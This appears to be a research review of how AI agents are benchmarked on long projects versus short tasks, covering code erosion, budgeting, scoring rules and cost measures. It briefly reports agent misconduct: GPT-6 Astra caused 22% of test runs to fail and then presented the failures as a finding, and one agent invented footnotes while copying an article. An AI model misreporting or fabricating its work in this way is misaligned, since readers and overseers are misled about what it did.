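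No model completed any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. It passed all the tests for the new work at 28.1% of stages, so in nearly half of those, something from an earlier stage was broken. Across all the models, the share of stages that passed the most basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains an agent's code across 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

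Agents' code also became more tangled as it grew. Orlanski and colleagues measure a function's complexity by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its length in lines. Their "erosion" score is the share of a program's total complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects over their histories. In one run, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

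The evidence that tangled code causes the falling pass rates is weak. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, its average erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The extra instructions may have distracted it from the task. Later stages may also simply be harder, and the experiment didn't test agents starting a late stage from clean code. It also has no human completion times, so the decline can't be compared with METR's slopes.

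### Limited memory and lost notes

One explanation for these failures is that the agent loses information from earlier in the task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On longer work, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent saved it in a file. Short tasks avoid this problem because they fit in the window whole.

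Kirgis and colleagues think lost context explains why their agents acknowledged rules early in the run and later ignored them, but the evidence is mixed. A software fault wiped the agent's accumulated context 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and they saw no difference in the quality of the papers. The run with more resets scored one point lower, but on a different question with a different grader. GPT-5.6 Sol reread a file of instructions at every turn and still delivered a paper without appendices. In MirrorCode, agents worked through repeated compaction, in one case for 19 days, but they could use the tests to check for anything they had forgotten.

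Losing notes between sessions is a similar problem. In SlopCodeBench, each stage starts a new session with the code but not the earlier conversation, so the agent has to work out the reasons for its own design from the code alone. Orlanski and colleagues didn't run a version in which agents kept the conversation, so the effect of losing it is unknown. Keeping notes may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even though they could write down lessons.

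### Misjudging time and money

Both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though they could check the balance at any time. One of them declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human work how much can be done in an hour, and don't recognize that they can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

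Poor budgeting does more damage on long projects, where an early decision can waste days, but stopping too soon affects shorter projects too. The 2025 freelance agents stopped on their own with most of their $30 budget unspent, whether the project had taken a person 3 hours or 300 hours.

### Checking pictures, sound and 3D models

Mazeika and colleagues say many failures happen because agents can't check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out. An agent can check a paragraph by rereading it, but to check a 3D model it has to open the file in the right program, turn the model around and recognize what is wrong.

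In 2025, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it could operate a desktop with a screen and mouse. That difference is too small to show that the desktop hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. The Center's newer agents have better tools for looking at their work, but the automated judge's mistakes suggest that the weakness remains.

Poor visual checking affects short work as much as long work. An agent that doesn't notice crude prongs on a ring will miss them whether the job takes a jeweler three hours or thirty. Length adds to the problem when a project has many views that must match, because the agent has to compare pictures with each other as well as judge each one. A house can change between views because each picture was generated separately, which could happen in a job with only two pictures. Rendering both pictures from the same 3D model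 would prevent this, but a larger memory wouldn't.

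## What changes when the unit is a project rather than a task?

The same work can pass or fail depending on the unit of work, the piece that counts as one success or failure. The Remote Labor Index grades whole projects, so a bathroom design commission can fail because a sink moves between two views. A grader who judged each drawing separately would pass nearly all of them.

### One commission, several scores

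Suppose again that the bathroom and apartment commission takes a designer forty hours. The hours and AI results below are invented, though agents' actual 3D work on this project has been weak.

| Part | Designer's hours | AI's version acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing of the old floor plan | 2 | Yes |
| Six furniture layouts | 6 | Yes |
| Three bathroom designs with 3D files | 18 | No |
| Ceiling and lighting plan | 3 | Yes |
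| Toilet installation plan | 2 | Yes |
| Electrical layout | 3 | No |
| Floor finish plan | 2 | Yes |
| Making the parts agree and assembling the package | 4 | Not done |

The AI drew five of the seven parts acceptably, which is 71%. Those five parts would have taken the designer 15 of the 40 hours, so the score weighted by hours is 38%. Under all-or-nothing acceptance the score is zero, because the client can't use the package without an acceptable drawing of the bathroom.

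The AI saves the designer fewer than 15 hours, because someone has to check which parts are good. In GDPval, experts took 109 minutes on average to review a model's attempt, or 27% of the 404 minutes they needed to do the work themselves. At that rate, the designer would spend 9.7 hours checking all seven parts and save 5.3 hours, or 13% of the project. A designer who already knows that AI is bad at 3D rooms would do that part without it and delegate the other six. Checking would then take 4.9 hours, and the saving would rise to 10.1 hours, or 25%.

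These scores also change differently as models improve. If a better model also gets the electrical layout right, the share of acceptable parts rises from 71% to 86% and the designer saves three more hours. But the client still rejects the package, and the acceptance score stays at zero until a model can do everything, including the final four hours of work, when the parts are fitted together.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week projects with thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, or about three of 91. The strongest models usually satisfied the obvious requirements and missed details that they could find only by combining several sources.

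Strict scoring can also turn a small difference between models into a large one. Suppose an assignment has 20 independent requirements. A model that meets each one 95% of the time would meet all 20 on 36% of assignments, and a model that meets each one 97% of the time would do so on 54%. This may partly explain why the gap between two models varies so much across tests in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test that gives partial credit, but passed at more than twice Fable's rate on a set of legal assignments where one invented citation means a score of zero. The tests cover different work, so the scoring rule may not be the main reason.

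### Counting projects, hours or dollars

Evaluators who score whole projects still have to decide how much weight to give each one. The automation rate weights every project equally, so a project consisting of two Facebook ads counts as much as a 450-hour commission. The log-normal estimate of project times shows how much this weighting matters.

| Human completion time | Share of projects | Share of all hours |
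|---|---|---|
| 7 hours or less | 36% | 4% |
| 7 to 40 hours | 46% | 29% |
| 40 to 100 hours | 12% | 26% |
| More than 100 hours | 6% | 41% |

Projects longer than 40 hours make up about 18% of the index by count and about two thirds by hours. An agent that completed every project up to 40 hours and failed all the longer ones would score 82% by count and 33% by hours.

Weighting by hours answers a sensible question, namely how much of the work AI could take over, but it makes the score much noisier. For a log-normal distribution, the number of equally weighted projects that would give the same precision is:

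effective number = N × (median / mean)²

The 240 projects have a median length of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, so weighting them by hours gives an effective sample size of 38. If Fable 5's success didn't depend on length, as the Center for AI Safety's test suggests, its hour-weighted score would also be around 15.8%. But the typical chance error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when every project counts equally.

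Mazeika and colleagues also weight projects by price. Their "dollars earned" measure adds up what freelancers charged for the projects the agent completed.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
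| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent had a lower success rate by dollar value than by number of projects, but there were too few successes to show that AI could do only the cheaper work. The median project paid $200, while a few that paid thousands raised the mean to $632.60. Manus's six successful projects paid $1,720 in total, an average of $287, which is more than the median. By a rough calculation, six projects picked at random would pay that total or less about a third of the time.

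### The falling price of a bundle of work

Mazeika and colleagues' other money measure, "autoflation", treats the index like the basket of goods in a consumer price index. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle falls when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the freelancers' fees)

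Autoflation is the percentage by which AI lowers the total cost of a set of projects. The metric treats a failed AI deliverable as having infinite cost, so the freelancer's fee stays in the total. Suppose freelancers charge $200, $600 and $5,000 for three projects, and an agent completes only the $200 one, for $3. The total falls from $5,800 to $5,603, which is autoflation of 3.4%.

The autoflation formula uses the cheapest result from any agent tested so far, so a new agent can raise autoflation but never lower it. At launch, Manus alone would have produced about 1.2%. All the launch agents together, including a second version of GPT-5 that operated a desktop, would have produced about 4.6% if no two had completed the same project. The true figure lies between 1.2% and 4.6%.

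Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, although a real buyer doesn't know in advance which projects an agent can do. Suppose someone had given all 240 projects to Manus at the launch agents' average cost of $2.34 each, then spent 11.4 minutes checking each result, as evaluators did. The runs would have cost $562. The checking would have taken 46 hours and cost about $1,000 at the $22 an hour that freelancers earned. The total of nearly $1,600 would have offset almost all of the $1,720 saving. Checking would probably take a real client longer, because evaluators had a finished freelance version to compare with.

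Better agents have made failed attempts more expensive. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If the 15.8% of projects it completed successfully accounted for 15.8% of the money, they were worth about $22,750, or $95 for each of the 240 attempts. An average cost above $95 per attempt would have eliminated the saving, even before the cost of checking the work. A buyer could avoid much of the cost of failed attempts by trying AI only on the kinds of project where it usually succeeds.

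### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested AI on work that its own staff can judge by their usual standards. It began in February 2026 with three tasks, which senior researcher Anson Ho describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho asked agents to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write a newsletter article from supplied data, and copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.

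All three attempts failed. The rebuilt website worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. Ho gave the AI about forty comments on the article over two rounds, then decided that starting again would be easier than fixing the remaining faults. On the copying task, one agent transferred the main text and then made up the footnotes.

The copying takes Ho about two hours, while the website would take a person several days. Ho still expected AI to manage the website first, with an even chance by late 2027, compared with mid-2028 for the copying. Agents were much better at writing code than at clicking through web pages.

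In October, Hong and colleagues expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Epoch AI, each model got about the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

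Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a rubric covering what Epoch AI would expect from an employee, where 100% would mean that staff could safely hand the task over. Hong and colleagues say that staff would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

They also warn that meeting 65% of the items doesn't put a model 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier ones. In research design, for example, models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. The leading models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic after seeing many of Epoch AI's own, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

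A single rubric item can matter more than all the others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them. A reader who trusted the report would have learned something false, however well written the code and summary were.

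Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in and Fable 5.1 had passed it, 1 of 12 outputs would have been acceptable instead of 0 of 11. Removing tasks that AI can already do makes a test more useful for tracking progress, but it also makes the score understate how much of the job AI does.

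A second round in November included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. Hong found that they still fell short of the standard for employees. The reports cover one small organization, and its staff chose the tasks, wrote the rubric and graded the work. But those staff would also use the output, so they are well placed to judge whether it is good enough.

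### The case for small units

Economists usually study automation by dividing jobs into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* does this for AI research, rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI now automates them. One advantage of this approach is that the tasks match how people use AI. In a March 2026 survey of 2,000 US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, 62.5% of users did only one or two quick tasks with AI on their busiest day, according to InfoCom's *Ένας στους πέντε εργαζόμενους αναφέρει αντικατάσταση εργασιών από την AI* (2026). Only about 6% relied on it heavily for complex projects.

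A worker can also benefit from AI that often fails. Patwardhan and colleagues analyzed what happens if an expert asks a model to do a GDPval task, reviews the result, and does the task without AI if the result isn't good enough. They found that this could save time and money compared with an expert working alone. Their cost estimates cover only OpenAI's models, because they couldn't get figures for the others.

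The averages show how the saving arises. If w is the share of attempts that the expert accepts, and the model's own running time is negligible, then:

expected time = 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

The table uses each model's win-or-tie rate as w.

| Win-or-tie rate | Expected time per task | Compared with 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 462 minutes | 14% longer |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 355 minutes | 12% shorter |
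| 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 321 minutes | 21% shorter |
| 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 214 minutes | 47% shorter |

The break-even point is 109/404, or 27%. Below that, experts spend more time reading bad drafts than they save on good ones.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who asks for another attempt before giving up. If every attempt were independent, an expert who kept asking GPT-5 until it succeeded would need about 280 minutes on average. But METR found that agents usually either pass a given task every time or fail it every time. If GPT-5 always failed the same tasks, a second attempt would only add another review, and the average would rise to 422 minutes, which is longer than doing the work without AI.

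The formula probably understates the benefit of a single attempt, since it assumes that a losing draft is worthless. Graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as "acceptable but subpar", and an expert may be able to repair such a draft. If repairing one took half as long as starting again, the average time for GPT-5 would be 232 minutes, a saving of 43%. But repair can also take longer than rewriting, as Ho's forty comments suggest.

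The estimate also assumes that experts catch the bad drafts. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. The sender may well have saved time, but measuring only the sender's hours would miss the time others lost.

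### The case for whole projects

Before an AI can draw the electrical layout for a project, someone has to decide that the project needs one, choose the final furniture layout it depends on, and write down what the drawing must show. Afterward, someone has to check the drawing against the lighting plan. A test that covers only the drawing leaves out all of this work.

GDPval leaves out the work of figuring out what the task is, which probably helps the models. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* draws a similar conclusion from the scores by occupation. Models did well when they were given a brief, a dataset and formatting rules, and less well in many occupations where people have to work out what a client really wants.

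This extra work limits how much time AI can save by doing the parts. Suppose an AI did all seven parts of the bathroom commission acceptably. The designer would still spend 9.7 hours reviewing them and 4 hours making them agree, so the project would take 13.7 hours instead of 40, and the client would still need a designer. Better drawings wouldn't reduce those 13.7 hours unless the designer trusted them enough to check less, or the AI could also make the parts agree.

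Comparing the two evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval shows AI has great potential to assist workers but can't measure whether AI can complete a project from end to end. Testing a whole project also covers the work of dividing it into tasks and combining the results.

However, the index includes only part of the work of specifying a project, because its briefs are already complete. AA-Briefcase leaves more of this work to the model, which has to find the relevant facts among thousands of files. That may be one reason full successes are so rare there.

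All-or-nothing scoring also hides progress, because an empty folder and a nearly finished apartment design both count as failures. Mazeika and colleagues therefore have evaluators judge which of two agents' deliverables is closer to completing the project, then turn the results into Elo scores. The ChatGPT agent ranked third by Elo score among the six agents tested at launch, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, although it completed fewer projects than either.

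Even a perfect score on projects wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. Ho expects the hard part of the work to shift to other tasks as AI improves. If AI becomes better than Epoch AI's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff will still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Jones that people and AI together should outperform either alone, but that using AI alone will eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess.

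Until then, a project score and a task score can differ greatly for the same work because they measure different things. If AI saved designers 25% of their hours on every commission like the bathroom one, and the number of commissions stayed the same, three designers could do the work of four while the automation rate remained at zero. A firm deciding how many designers to employ would care about the 25% saving, while a homeowner deciding whether to hire a designer at all would care about the automation rate.
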